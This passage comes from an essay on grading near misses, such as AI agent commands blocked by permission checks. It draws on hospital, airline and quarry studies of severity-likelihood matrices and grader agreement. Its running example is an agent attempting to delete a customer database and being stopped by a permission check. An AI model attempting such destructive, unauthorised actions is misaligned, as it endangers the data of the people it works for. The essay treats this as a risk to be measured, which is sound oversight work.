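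The blocked deletion would be the equivalent of "capacity". A deletion that failed only because the agent misspelled the database's name would be a potential serious loss. The categories show that difference without lowering either event's severity, but they leave out how reliable the control is and how often it is needed.

A company could also report all six fields without combining them. Woodier's (2023) doctoral thesis on hospitals and other safety-critical industries, *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, reproduces a hospital tool that comes close to this. It has separate scores for the worst potential outcome, how often the event occurs, how staff discovered it, the number of barriers and their quality.

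Separate fields preserve the most information and need no multiplication. But a manager with 200 forms still has to decide which to read first, and will probably combine the fields informally. Combining the actual severity with the likelihood of a deletion would recreate the mismatched pair. Printing the outcome sentence next to the two ratings that describe it would make this mistake less likely.

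### Whether reviewers get too many alarming grades

One could object that almost anything could have been serious, so grading potential severity will give reviewers more high grades than they can handle. A study of an American sand and gravel company gives this some support. In *Learning from Workers' Near-miss Reports to Improve Organizational Management*, Haas, Demich and McGuire used a matrix with five bands on each axis to grade 167 near misses that workers had reported in one quarter of 2018. They rated 30% as high risk and 26% as critical.

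Severity alone would have been little use for setting priorities, since 76 of the 167 events could have caused a permanent disability or a death. Adding the likelihood rating narrowed the list to 24 events that were both likely to happen and likely to cause a disability or a single death, and Haas and colleagues singled these out for immediate attention.

Other organisations have given far fewer high grades. *Investigation and Reporting of Accidents 2002* (2002), a collection of workshop papers edited by Johnson, includes figures from British Airways, which graded safety reports by severity and probability of recurrence. High-risk events made up 123 of 4,613 reports in 1994 (2.7%) and 19 of 9,345 in 2001 (0.2%). The airline credited its risk management for the fall. Stricter use of the high grade could also have contributed, and the growing number of reports would have lowered the percentage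 in any case.

The share of high grades therefore seems to depend heavily on what people report and where the company sets its bands. Gravel workers probably didn't report trivial events, while airline crews had to report anything with possible safety implications. Logs of blocked agent commands are probably more like the airline's reports, because a permission check also refuses many harmless commands.

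The number of near misses is a more serious problem for agents. Three researchers took about 12 hours to grade the 167 near misses together, or a little over four minutes per near miss. At that pace, a company whose checks block 10,000 commands a month would need about 720 hours of meetings to grade them. Woodier found that some researchers in the hospital literature argue that reporting every event could overwhelm the reporting system. Grading classes of attempts instead of single commands reduces the work, but someone has to check that no class contains a few much worse commands.

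### Whether developers get credit for good safeguards

An agent with an excellent permission check gets the same severity as one with no check at all. Developers may object to this, and the complaint is fair for schemes that grade only potential severity. A form with both axes credits the check in the likelihood. The check lowers the deletion's score from 25 to 20, and if the company improves it until it misses only one command in 1,000, the grade becomes (5, 2) and the score falls to 10. That improvement lowers the risk from extreme to high on the NPSA bands.

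The bands can still hide an improvement. Halving the check's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.025 would lower the rate from 1 to 0.5 deletions a year and the likelihood to 3. Halving the probability again would lower the rate to 0.25 a year but change nothing on the matrix. A developer who wants credit for the second reduction should be able to point to the rate in field 5.

A company can also recognise a working safeguard outside the grade, as the electricity companies do with "capacity". Some hospitals call an intercepted error a "good catch". Woodier describes a hospital system for "close calls" that received only 175 reports in three years. Reports increased by 1,500% after the hospital changed the name and added incentives. Because the hospital made both changes together, we can't tell how much the name mattered.

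With agents, it would be a mistake to reward the number of catches. An agent that tries to delete the database more often produces more catches, so the team responsible for the worse agent would look better. It is fairer to judge the check by its failure probability and the agent by its number of attempts.

### Whether graders agree

The remaining objection is that potential severity is speculation, because nobody saw the harm. If so, two careful graders could grade the same blocked action very differently.

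The best comparison is a study at a German hospital where a pharmacist checked orders for intravenous nutrition before anyone prepared them. Three senior specialists in newborn care from other hospitals graded the 118 errors the pharmacist had caught as if each had reached the patient (Hermanspann, Schoberer and colleagues, 2017, *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*). This kept the pharmacist's check out of the severity grade, just as a grader would leave out the permission check.

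All three specialists chose the same category for only 23 errors (20%), all in the mildest category available. At least two agreed on 85 errors (72%), including those 23, and all three chose different categories for 27 (23%). One of those 27 was an order that gave a one-day-old baby's age as 28 years. Hermanspann and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the difficulty of judging hypothetical harm and to the lack of national guidelines, which left the specialists to rely on their own hospitals' standards.

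The results are also relevant to the worry about alarming grades. Even with the pharmacist's check left out, a majority rated only 12% of the errors as potentially harmful enough to need intervention.

Accident investigators don't do much better. Karanikas and Kaspers (2016), in *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, had ten of them assess the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the risk level of 12 real events, and found low to moderate agreement.

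People also disagree about how to rate harm that has already happened. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) reports surveys in which hospital safety managers rated nine written scenarios on a scale of harm. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for no better than chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.51 with one version of the scale and 0.47 with the next. Among more experienced raters, it reached 0.58.

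Raters can also disagree with their own earlier ratings. Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors*, had 40 health professionals rate nine scenarios twice and found marked differences between the two sets of ratings and between professions. Switching to actual severity would therefore remove the speculation, but raters would still disagree.

Training and detailed rules seem to greatly improve agreement between graders. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists graded the potential severity of prescribing errors after practising on the same patient records and discussing their differences. Their lowest kappa for severity was 0.76 before the study began and 1.0 a year later. There were only three pharmacists, so a large company with many graders might not match this.

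Before the electricity companies developed their model, safety leaders used their own methods to decide whether each of 14 incidents could have caused a serious injury or death. They agreed 64% of the time on average, where 50% would be an even split. One reason was that some considered only the hazard while others also considered the controls, the same ambiguity that leads to double counting. After they wrote rules for this and other points, agreement rose above 95% over four rounds of test cases. The same people wrote and tested the rules, so newcomers would probably agree less often.

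Graders can all agree on a wrong grade. If every grader in a company enters $100 and once a year for the blocked deletion, they agree perfectly and all understate the risk by a factor of about 10,000. A trial of the form should therefore measure both how often graders agree and how often their entries pass the three checks. One group could use the form and another an ordinary matrix. Both would grade the same blocked actions, taken from logs where the researchers already know the number of attempts and failures.

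Until someone runs such a trial, a company can have two people fill in the form separately and compare their outcome sentences before their ratings. If one wrote "loses the customer database" and the other wrote "loses a day's orders, because the backup works", they disagree about the backup, and a test restore can settle it. If the sentences match but the severity bands differ, the graders probably disagree about the cost, and they can record a range instead of a single figure.
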